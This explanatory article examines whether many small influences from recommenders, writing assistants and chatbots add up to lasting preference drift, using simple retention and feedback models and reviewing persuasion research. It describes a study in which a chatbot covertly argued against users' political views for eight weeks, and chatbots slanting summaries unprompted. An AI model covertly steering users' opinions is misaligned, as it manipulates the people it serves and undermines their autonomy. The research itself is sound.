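# Cumulative preference drift from repeated small influences by AI systems

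## What it means for preferences to drift

Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants, likes or believes, made up of steps too small to notice individually. Age, habit and the company people keep have always changed them this way. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another cause, because many people now use software every day that picks what they watch, suggests what they write or talks with them, and that adapts to them over time. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy are studying how much change these systems cause and when it should concern people.

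Nora, an imaginary office worker, watches ten recommended videos a day. She accepts about twenty suggested sentence endings each working day in her emails and reports, and on four evenings a week she talks to a chatbot about how things are going. Over a year, that comes to roughly 3,650 videos, 4,600 completions (over 230 working days) and 200 conversations. None of them matters much on its own. She could have skipped any video, deleted any completion or closed any chat, and she probably couldn't name one that changed her mind about anything. Yet suppose that by December she enjoys different things than she did in January, or has a different view of immigration. Could these small influences have added up to that change?

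It is logically possible for differences that are each negligible to add up to one that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might rate any two neighbours as equally good. But someone who likes coffee black clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The same entry describes a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man carries an implanted device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each only negligibly more painful than the one below it. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

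Both examples, though, assume that each small change lasts. Sugar stays in the cup, and Quinn forbids the man to turn the dial back. Whether the effect of a recommended video lasts until the next one arrives is an empirical question, and the effects of many influences may well fade sooner.

### Preferences, tastes, attitudes and beliefs

Strictly, a preference is a comparison between options, such as Nora preferring jazz to silence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the word much more broadly, for any conscious or automatic mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. The broader sense suits the study of drift better because a habit or an emotional reaction can shift without the person ever comparing two options. A taste is a lasting liking for a kind of thing, such as jazz or spicy food.

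An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, distinguish it from a belief, which is a judgement of how likely a thing is to have a certain attribute. For example, "a carbon tax raises petrol prices" is a belief, while being in favour of the tax is an attitude. Evidence can in principle settle the belief, but usually can't settle the attitude on its own. Still, someone who changes her belief about petrol prices may well change her attitude to the tax.

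*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers, from shallowest to deepest: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A change in momentary wants is weak evidence of a change in abstract values. Nora can binge on cooking videos all spring without changing anything she would call a value.

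Researchers rarely measure a preference in the strict sense. Experiments on persuasion and on writing assistants mostly measure how far people agree with a statement, which reflects an attitude or sometimes a belief. Studies of recommended content often infer tastes from clicks, plays or purchases alone. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one that people report a stated preference.

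Neither people's behaviour nor what they say they want is a clean measure of their preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that you cannot work out what a person prefers from her behaviour without some assumption about how rational she is. If Nora watches videos until two in the morning, she may love them or she may be bad at stopping, and her viewing history is consistent with both. Asking her is also unreliable, because her answer depends partly on how the question is put. Kanwal and Tran point to classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical.

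Albarracin and colleagues explain that an attitude can be a stored memory or a judgement that a person forms on the spot from whatever is in mind. So when someone's rating goes up ten minutes after she reads an AI-written argument, she may have a new attitude, or she may just still be thinking of the argument. Only a later measurement can distinguish the two.

### What the systems do

A recommender is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show a person next on a video, music, shopping or news service. It records what the person picks and uses that record, often along with the records of similar users, to choose the next items. Companies usually design it to increase clicks, purchases or time spent on the service.

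A writing assistant suggests text while a person types, from the end of a sentence to a whole paragraph. The person can accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The words she accepts become part of what she writes under her own name.

A companion chatbot holds an ongoing conversation with a user, as a friend, partner or confidant would, and often remembers earlier talks. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which compose a new reply for each user and tend to agree with what the user already thinks, with older systems that only retrieve and rank content. Many people use general-purpose assistants in the same way as companion chatbots, so the category has no sharp boundary.

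Lopez-Lopez and colleagues also define drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline towards a state that would not typically come about without the interaction. Their paper presents conjectures and reports no measurements, and their definition has a drawback for anyone who wants to measure drift, because it includes the cause. It is safer to use "drift" for gradual change from any source, and then ask how much of it an AI system caused.

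### Separating the system's share from the rest

Suppose cooking videos made up 10% of what Nora watched in January and 30% in December. Perhaps she moved to a flat with a decent kitchen and would have looked for recipes whatever the recommender did. Perhaps the recommender kept showing her cooking videos until she came to enjoy them. Or perhaps she likes them as much as she did in January, and the recommender now shows her three times as many.

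A little mathematics makes the last possibility clear. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, treat preferences as something hidden that a researcher can only infer from choices, and for that they need a rule linking the two. In their simulations the rule is:

chance of choosing an item ∝ (its share of the list) × exp(β × its value to the user)

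The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how closely choices follow liking. If Nora values cooking videos just as much as everything else, the exponential terms are equal and drop out. Cooking then makes up 10% of her choices when it fills 10% of the list and 30% when it fills 30%, even though her tastes haven't changed. If cooking stays at 10% of the list, its exponential term has to grow to almost four times that of other videos to reach 30% of her choices (0.1 × 3.86 ÷ (0.1 × 3.86 + 0.9) = 0.30), which is a real change of taste. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the record of what Nora watched alone, but can if they also have the lists and the rule is roughly right.

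The baseline is the path a person's preferences would have taken without the AI system's influence. The induced shift is the part of a change that the system caused, which is the person's current preference minus the baseline on the same date. Suppose Nora rates her liking for cooking at 4 out of 7 in January and 5.5 in December, but would have reached 5 anyway because of her new kitchen. Her rating rose by 1.5 points, and the induced shift is 0.5.

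Comparing her ratings at two dates can also miss an induced shift. If her rating is 4 at both dates but would have fallen to 3 without the influence, as she lost interest, the induced shift is one point even though her rating didn't change. A recommender that keeps serving last year's taste could plausibly do this. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users who received random lists drifted in one direction while users of two trained recommenders drifted in the opposite one, so the users' initial preferences were a poor substitute for the baseline.

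Nora lives her year only once, so researchers can't observe her baseline and have to estimate it. The simplest way is to use a comparable group of people who did not receive the influence.

### How much preferences move without any help

Baseline preferences change over time. Kanwal and Tran list many ordinary causes. For example, adolescents become more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, older people put more weight on close relationships, and hunger alone can make a person less patient.

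Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured some of this while building *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed. To make the test's simulated users realistic, they first surveyed real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from food and daily rhythms to risk and work style, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey, they said whether the event had happened and rated the same six again.

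Li and colleagues counted an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Three points is a large change on a seven-point scale, equal to the distance from neutral to "strongly like". Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this threshold (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average.

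The figure depends heavily on the threshold. 69.6% of events qualify with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two points, and only 6.6% with four. The participants had also chosen the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so the result doesn't carry over to preferences in general. The calculation leaves out events that people cancelled or delayed, which would have been a useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell how many of these jumps came from the event and how many came from people answering the same question differently two weeks apart. The sample was also unusual, since all but one of the participants reported an age between 18 and 39, and 86.9% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training. The survey didn't test any influence from AI.

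Studies of drift seem to need a comparison group. Without one, a researcher who surveys chatbot users in January and again in April will find that many people's answers changed, some by a lot, and could wrongly attribute all of the change to the chatbot. Averaging over many people helps somewhat, because the effects of upheavals in their private lives differ and partly cancel out, while a system that favours one side pushes everybody the same way. But an election or a cold winter also pushes everybody the same way, and averaging can't separate those effects from the system's.

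### Units of change

Researchers use different scales, and to compare their results they often express a shift in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ on a scale. Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and an SD of 25. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. Now an AI-written message raises everyone's rating by 2.5 points, which is 0.1 SD. Count everyone above 50 as a supporter, and support has gone from 50% to about 54%. That is a rise of four percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. (It is also an 8% increase, which sounds more impressive and describes the same change.)

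The same 2.5 points would be 0.5 SD on a question where answers vary so little that the SD is only 5, so a large shift in SD can reflect broad agreement as much as a strong influence. An average shift of 2.5 points could also mean either that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved 25 points and the rest did not move. These outcomes are very different when the question is how much an individual's preferences drift.

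### The reversibility test

A common way to judge an influence, the reversibility test, is to accept it if the person can easily resist or undo it. A well-known model for this test is the nudge, an idea popularised in 2008 by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Franklin and colleagues note that people who work on changing behaviour defend the practice on similar grounds, saying that they influence choices without limiting or forcing them. Each of the roughly 8,450 influences in Nora's year passes the test, because she can skip a video in a second, delete a completion with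 a keystroke or two, and close the chat whenever she likes.

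## When small effects add up and when they fade

Whether Nora's 8,450 small influences amount to anything depends largely on how much of each one remains when later ones arrive. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a writing assistant raises Nora's support for a carbon tax by 1 point a month on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with her baseline, and 40% of any shift is still there a month later. That share is the retention, r. Call the new influence each month s, and the total induced shift just after month t's influence x(t). Then:

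x(t+1) = r × x(t) + s

After the first month the shift is 1 point. A month later 0.4 of it remains and the assistant adds another point, for a total of 1.4. Over the next three months the shift reaches 1.56, 1.62 and 1.65. Growth slows because a bigger shift loses more each month, and it stops when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. At that level the shift x no longer changes, so x = r × x + s, which gives x = s/(1 − r). For Nora that is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 points, and the shift never exceeds this however long she uses the assistant. If she stopped, it would fall to 0.67 points after a month and 0.27 after two.

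Marketing researchers use the same equation to model the effect of advertising on sales. In *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026), for example, the effective exposure in each period is the new advertising plus a fixed fraction of the previous period's effective exposure.

### When part of the effect stays

In the equation, whatever remains of an influence keeps fading at the same rate. If instead 60% of each influence disappears within a month and the other 40% stays for good, the shift keeps growing with each new influence. This could happen if Nora forgets the wording of a suggested sentence but remembers a fact in it. After 12 months, the 11 older influences contribute 0.4 points each and the newest contributes 1 point, so the shift is 11 × 0.4 + 1 = 5.4 points. After five years it is 24.6 points.

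Suppose a survey finds that 40% of an influence's effect remains after one month. The effect may be shrinking by the same proportion each month, or the remaining 40% may be permanent. A second survey at two months would distinguish the two, because 16% would remain in the first case and 40% in the second. We therefore can't calculate the long-run total of repeated influences from a single retention figure, such as the 14% of an AI's persuasive effect that remained at a later follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

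The remaining effect can matter even if it isn't permanent. If 40% is left after a month and then shrinks by only 5% a month, the total reaches 4.4 points after a year and levels off at 9 points. That ceiling is more than five times the one under steady fading, even though 40% is left after a month in both cases.

The effects of persuasion often seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported on an experiment by Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby in which people read newspaper opinion pieces. About half of the effect on their views was gone after 10 days, but their views changed little between day 10 and day 30. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* also found that about half the original effect remained after 10 days, on average across 18 experiments. Neither result shows how much would remain after a year.

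Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, studied how fast the effects of political advertising decay. They matched roughly 12,000 interviews from the 2000 US presidential campaign with the television ads that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. Their main estimate is that an ad loses half its effect in about four days, but this depends a lot on the curve they fit. A curve that loses a fixed proportion each day, as in Nora's equation, gives 11 days, while a curve that drops fast and then flattens gives two. The fast-then-flat curves fit slightly better, and about 5% to 10% of the effect remained after 42 days.

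That small remainder added up in the presidential race, but only because the ads continued. Hill and colleagues simulated a candidate who runs two ads a day for six weeks against an opponent who runs one a day. By election day, the surviving effects of the first five weeks added up to about as much as the effect of the last week. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, they found essentially no effect that lasted beyond five days. They concluded that votes in such races can be "rented" but not "bought", although most of these races had too little early advertising to rule out a lasting effect.

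### Influences that cancel

So far every influence has pushed Nora the same way. Suppose instead that each of 100 permanent influences moves her one point, up or down depending on a coin toss. Two tosses leave her at +2, 0, 0 or −2, all equally likely. The average of the squares of those numbers is 2, so her typical distance from the start is √2, or about 1.4 points. Each further toss adds 1 to the average square. After 100 tosses her typical distance is √100, or 10 points, whereas 100 pushes in the same direction would have moved her 100 points. If the influences also fade by 60% between tosses, her typical distance stays below about 1.1 points, however many tosses there are.

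If we again assume that nothing fades, even a slight lean eventually outweighs chance. Suppose each influence moves a preference by a hundredth of a point, with 55% pushing it up and 45% pushing it down. After 100 influences, the lean and chance each contribute about 0.1 points. After 10,000, which would take Nora a little over a year, the lean contributes 10 points and chance only about 1.

In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in skill between major-league baseball players explain only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit on a single attempt. The median guess among psychologists he surveyed at Yale was 25%. Yet over 1,000 attempts, a batter well above average gets about 320 hits and one well below average gets about 220, while luck typically changes either total by only about 14. Abelson suggested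 that the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate in the same way.

A hit in April still counts in September, so baseball has a retention of 100%, but persuasion usually retains less. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that psychological research is unlikely to meet Abelson's assumptions, and that a long-run effect can be smaller than the effect at a single moment. It recommends measuring long-run effects directly when they are what matters.

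Small effects also cancel out when people with opposing aims compete for the same audience. In the last week of the 2000 campaign, viewers in the contested states saw an average of 25 ads a day for George W. Bush and 20 for Al Gore. Hill and colleagues estimate that this imbalance gained Bush only 0.64 percentage points of the vote. Nora's writing assistant has no competitor suggesting the opposite in the same document, so if it leans one way, any opposing influence has to come from elsewhere in her life.

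### When repetition does less each time

The fiftieth argument for a carbon tax may have less effect than the first, a pattern called saturation. Suppose the first influence shifts a preference by 1 point, each later one has 80% of the effect of the one before, and nothing fades. The total shift is 4.7 points after 12 influences and can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Fading also produces a ceiling, but a shift that depends on repeated influence shrinks once the influence stops, while a saturated shift whose effects last stays at 4.7 points.

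Marketing models typically assume saturation, meaning that each additional showing of an ad has less effect. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026), for example, describes the hundredth showing of an ad to the same audience as less effective than the first. But *When Predictive Fit Misleads* also considers S-shaped curves, in which the first few exposures do little and the next ones do more. In that case, multiplying the effect of one exposure by ten would underestimate the effect of ten exposures.

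Measuring how much a repeated message adds is hard. Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, compared people who read one partisan news article about legalising marijuana with people who read two, a week apart. For articles from Fox News, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of two ran from about −5 to +5.7 times the effect of one, too wide to show whether the effects added up. They calculated that even a simplified experiment would need about 12,000 participants to detect the difference between one article and two if the second had as much effect as the first.

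One more message can also have a weak effect even when all the messages together have a large one. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) suggests that attitudes may respond to the average of what people see rather than the total amount. Ten extra cooking videos would barely change the average of the 3,650 videos Nora watches in a year. But a recommender that picks all 3,650 largely determines that average, so an experiment that adds ten videos could miss most of the recommender's influence.

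### Feedback

Recommenders and many chatbots adapt to their users, so a shift in Nora's preferences can change what she receives next. Suppose that for every point she has already shifted, the system adds g points of extra influence the following month. The equation becomes:

x(t+1) = r × x(t) + s + g × x(t) = (r + g) × x(t) + s

The ceiling is now s/(1 − r − g). With r = 0.4 and g = 0.3, it doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 points. With g = 0.6, the extra influence exactly replaces what fades, so the shift grows by a full point every month and has no ceiling. If g is larger still, each month's increase is bigger than the last. In both cases, fading alone no longer stops the growth, though saturation would probably slow it well before Nora reached the scale's limit of 100.

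The table shows what happens when a 1-point influence is applied each month for a year and then removed. In the feedback rows, the system keeps responding to the shift that remains.

| Assumption | Shift after 12 months | Long-run ceiling if the influence continues | Shift 3 months after it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fading, 40% left each month | 1.7 | 1.67 | 0.1 |
| 40% left after a month, then 5% lost each month | 4.4 | 9 | 3.3 |
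| 40% stays for good | 5.4 | none | 4.8 |
| Steady fading with feedback of 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.33 | 1.1 |
| Steady fading with feedback of 0.6 | 12 | none | 12 |

Feedback is easy to count twice. If Nora keeps using an adaptive feed between an experiment and its follow-up, the feed may renew part of the shift. A follow-up that finds 70% of the effect remaining might therefore reflect 40% retention plus 30% from feedback. Adding another 30% for feedback would imply that the shift has no ceiling, when the correct ceiling is 3.33 points.

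Feedback can also work against a shift. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, point out that people may resist attempts to change their views. If Nora noticed the slant in her assistant's suggestions and started deleting them, g would be negative. At g = −0.2 the ceiling drops to 1.25 points.

### Path dependence and thresholds

If the effects of influences fade steadily, two people with different histories who receive the same influences from now on will eventually have the same induced shift, and both will return to their baselines if the influences stop. Under path dependence, where a person ends up depends on the earlier steps, so stopping the influence may not return them to where they started. One simple cause of path dependence is that part of an influence's effect is permanent.

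Small effects can also fade when they fall below a threshold. Anvari and colleagues describe systems that return to a stable set point after a disturbance, unless the disturbance is large enough to create a new set point. Their example is well-being, which tends to return to its usual level after changes in people's lives.

Suppose Nora joins a cooking class once her liking for cooking is 3 points above her baseline. She makes friends there, and the class then keeps her liking 5 points above baseline without the recommender. With one point added each month and steady fading, she never joins, because her liking levels off at 1.67 points above baseline. With feedback of 0.3, it reaches 2.94 points after the sixth month and 3.06 after the seventh. Her old tastes therefore return if the recommender stops showing her cooking videos after six months, but not if it stops after seven.

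When there is a threshold, the result also depends on timing, so the total influence isn't enough to predict it. Without feedback, 12 points of influence spread evenly over a year never take her past the threshold, but 4 points in a single month do.

The threshold here is invented, and researchers would have to establish a real one by experiment. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) similarly says that the differences left after people use AI can depend on the order, repetition and duration of use, and may fade, persist or even strengthen afterwards. Researchers should therefore measure persistence rather than infer it from a test taken straight after the interaction.

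### What a claim of accumulation must supply

In *Small Effects*, the psychologists Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow argued in 2021 that most psychological causes have small effects and that researchers shouldn't dismiss effects for being small. Anvari and colleagues worry that the article's readers now treat small effects as important too readily. Of the 48 citing papers they examined, 31 used the article to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered an argument against that importance. They ask anyone who says that a small effect will grow to name what would amplify it, what would counteract it, and why the amplification should be stronger.

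Whether small influences add up to preference drift depends on four quantities: direction, dose, retention, and feedback. Direction is how strongly the influences on one person lean one way after opposing ones cancel. Dose is how many influences she receives and how strong each is, including any loss of strength with repetition. Retention is how much of a shift lasts, and measuring it takes at least two follow-ups because a single follow-up can't distinguish steady fading from a shift that partly persists. Feedback is how much a shift changes the influences that come next.

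A claim that gives numbers for all four is specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose someone says that Nora's assistant will move her view of the carbon tax by 5 points in a year, by pushing it 1 point a month, with 40% of each push left after a month. If what is left keeps fading at that rate, reaching 5 points requires feedback of about 0.42. Without feedback, much of what is left after a month has to last for most of the year.

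## What repeated persuasive messages do to attitudes

Researchers can measure the cumulative effect of persuasive messages directly by repeating them for weeks, rather than multiplying the effect of one message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment of this kind, in which Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

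Compared with the group that used only the unmodified chatbot, eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. Those experiments assign people to a persuasive conversation, but a chatbot can't force its users into one.

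### How much the eight weeks can tell us

The covert chatbot argued only when the economic policy came up, and Kalla's abstract doesn't say how often that happened. The meaning of the result depends heavily on that number. Suppose that 40% of an argument's effect remains after a month and that what remains keeps fading at the same rate. If the topic came up once a week, a total effect of 0.034 SD means that each argument shifted attitudes by about 0.008 SD. If it came up every day, each argument shifted them by about 0.001 SD, which would mean that covert argument barely works. If it came up only once, shortly before the final survey, that one argument produced the whole 0.034 SD, and the experiment hardly tested repetition.

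The abstract doesn't give a margin of error either, but the sample size allows a rough guess. If the three groups were equally large, a plain comparison of two of them would have a 95% margin of about ±0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's initial answers might reduce that to about ±0.05 SD, if initial and final answers correlate at 0.8. The covert effect could therefore be zero or around 0.1 SD, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

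The long-term shift depends on how the effect fades. Under the steady fading assumed above, eight weeks of regular arguments already produce 82% of the maximum shift, so even years of covert arguments would produce a shift of only about 0.04 SD. If each weekly argument instead keeps its full effect for four weeks and 40% of that effect permanently, the same 0.034 SD shift after eight weeks would grow to about 0.14 SD after a year. The experiment is consistent with both patterns, and surveying the same people some months after the covert arguments stopped would help distinguish them.

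The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and the chatbot argued against views the participants already held. People may be easier to persuade on a question they've never considered, such as how to regulate a new technology. The experiment didn't test tastes or personal goals.

It's less clear whether arguing against people's views made persuasion harder for Kalla's chatbot. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they made anyone more confident. If that result holds generally, Kalla's chatbot had the easier task, since it was trying to weaken people's views rather than strengthen them.

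### Why one open conversation did more

Unlike the covert arguments, the open conversation had an undisguised purpose and presented the case in one sitting to someone who was there to discuss it. Other experiments suggest that the concentrated argument mattered much more than the openness.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points even when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. That was an estimated 1.8 points less than in the standard version (95% interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more). An AI that was not told to persuade, but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief by 11.6 points. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

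Disclosing that a chatbot is trying to persuade people may reduce its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found such a reduction in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK. This is compatible with the finding in *Just the Facts*, whose interval includes a moderate reduction. Neither finding suggests that Kalla's open conversation worked better because it was open.

The evidence for the importance of facts is better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers told the models which side to argue and randomly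 assigned them a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Comparing the strategies, they found that each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). This is a dose-response relationship of a sort, though within one conversation. It doesn't seem to be proportional. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved attitudes by 9.4 points, while a set of 500 conversations that a statistical model had picked as likely to be the most persuasive contained 22.1 claims and moved them by 15.9. That is about four times the claims for 1.7 times the effect. (The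 two sets also differed in other ways, such as which AI model was talking.)

These figures allow a rough check on Kalla's result. A covert aside containing two factual claims, at 0.30 points each, would move someone by 0.6 points, or 0.024 SD on a scale with an SD of 25. One such aside a week, fading steadily as before, would add up to about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. Kalla found a third of that. Perhaps the economic policy came up less than once a week, or perhaps people take less notice of a claim made while they're asking about something else. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it uses a slope from a different country and different issues.

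A conversation may also persuade more than a text with the same aim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written, an advantage of 41%. With the newer GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. Argyle (2025), in smaller experiments, found little or no advantage for interactive or tailored persuasion over one generic message. The two largely agree on tailoring. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the models information about the person added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. This is mildly reassuring about feedback, since it suggests that a chatbot doesn't become a far better persuader simply by knowing Nora's opinions.

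### How much of a conversation's effect remains

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again one month later. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. David Rand, a senior author, put the figure for Britain at around half, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He said about a third remained after a month in a separate US experiment. The immediate effect there was a shift of almost four points towards Kamala Harris among Donald Trump's supporters, so a third of it is little more than one point.

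The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed people for much longer. Participants discussed UK policies with either an AI or a skilled human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is the 14% retention mentioned earlier, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

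Together, the two studies suggest that the effect fades quickly in the first month and more slowly after that. With 40% of the effect left at one month and 14% left at five to ten months, the loss after the first month would be roughly 11% to 23% a month. If the effect had kept losing 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The studies used different models and different people, so this is only an estimate of the shape of the decline, but it resembles the pattern that researchers found for opinion pieces.

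How much the shifts accumulate depends heavily on the shape of the fading. Suppose Nora has one such persuasive conversation every month, always for the same side, and each works as well as the first. Under steady fading, her total shift would level off at 1.67 times the effect of one conversation. Under the slower fading, it would level off at between 2.7 and 4.6 times that effect. If one conversation moves her 10 points on a 100-point scale, the slower fading would produce a total shift of 27 to 46 points.

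Those totals are implausibly large, mainly because they don't account for saturation. So retention figures from single conversations don't measure how quickly the effect of each new conversation shrinks, which is the most important question here.

### Several conversations instead of one

An experiment could separate the effect of repetition from the fading of persuasion over time by randomly assigning people to one, three or ten persuasive conversations and surveying everyone at the same later date. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations between people and AI models, points out that studies often measure attitudes only once, right after a single exposure. It also notes that repeated conversations probably affect different outcomes to different degrees, including how certain people are and how they see the AI. Counting how many people changed sides would not measure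 their certainty or their view of the AI.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives one clue about which effects of repeated AI conversations build up. Discussing news items with an AI reduced participants' belief in misinformation but didn't give them a lasting skill at telling real news from fake. Participants had three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, for a total of 7,203 conversations of about nine turns each. The AI asked why they thought an item was real or fake and then presented evidence.

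If three sessions of coaching change people's minds about particular stories without changing how they judge the next story, then repeated persuasion may produce separate shifts more often than a general change of outlook. A dozen conversations about the carbon tax might change Nora's view of the tax but not her views on fuel duty or air travel. Three sessions in a month is not many, though, and coaching people in a skill is different from shifting their opinions.

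Studies of older media haven't settled how attitudes respond to repetition either. The comparison of one Fox News article with two, described earlier, was too imprecise to show whether the second added anything. In a much larger test, *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (2023), Minali Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media ads that urged people in five contested US states to vote against Donald Trump in the 2020 presidential election. They found no evidence that the programme changed turnout on average, but estimated that it raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. So months of repetition had only a very small effect, in the expected direction. The study measured whether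 people voted, not what they thought, so it can't rule out shifts in attitudes.

### Repetition without argument

Repeating something can affect people even without an argument. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words and unfamiliar characters up to 25 times each, and found that the more often they had seen one, the more favourably they judged it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 exposure curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rose with the number of exposures and then declined.

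Repetition also makes statements seem more likely to be true, which is called the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, people rated how likely various statements were to be true in three sessions, two weeks apart. Average ratings of the statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, so most of the gain came with the first repetition. Ratings of new statements stayed about the same.

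In 2021, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Belief in the statements kept rising with repetition, but the second exposure made the largest difference and later ones added less and less. The increase was roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the number of exposures added about the same amount, so going from one exposure to two would raise belief about as much as going from 16 to 32.

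On such a curve, the effect has no upper limit but accumulates very slowly. If Nora's assistant repeats the same claim every working day for a year, she sees it 230 times, which is just under eight doublings. The total effect would be about eight times that of the first repetition, and half of it would arrive in the first three weeks or so. This estimate ignores forgetting, which would reduce the total, and assumes that the assistant uses nearly the same wording each time. A chatbot that rewords its case every time may produce less of this effect, because familiarity with the particular statement is an important part of it.

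Neither effect needs the person's attention or agreement the way an argument does, so both are worth taking seriously for AI systems. But the experiments mostly used material people had no stake in, such as nonsense words and trivia. Someone who has voted the same way for twenty years may respond differently to a familiar sentence about taxes than to one about the length of a river.

### Slant that nobody asked for

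Kalla's chatbot had instructions to argue, but an ordinary chatbot can also lean one way without anyone intending it, for example in what it includes when it summarises a dispute. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study of unprompted slant in chatbot summaries, with 1,912 participants, Shu and colleagues remark that such effects could compound. Whether they do depends first on whether the slant stays in the same direction.

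*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a Princeton study of how far ChatGPT leans in practice. About a week after the November 2026 election, 167 people in five US states with close Senate races put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer without being told which setting had produced it.

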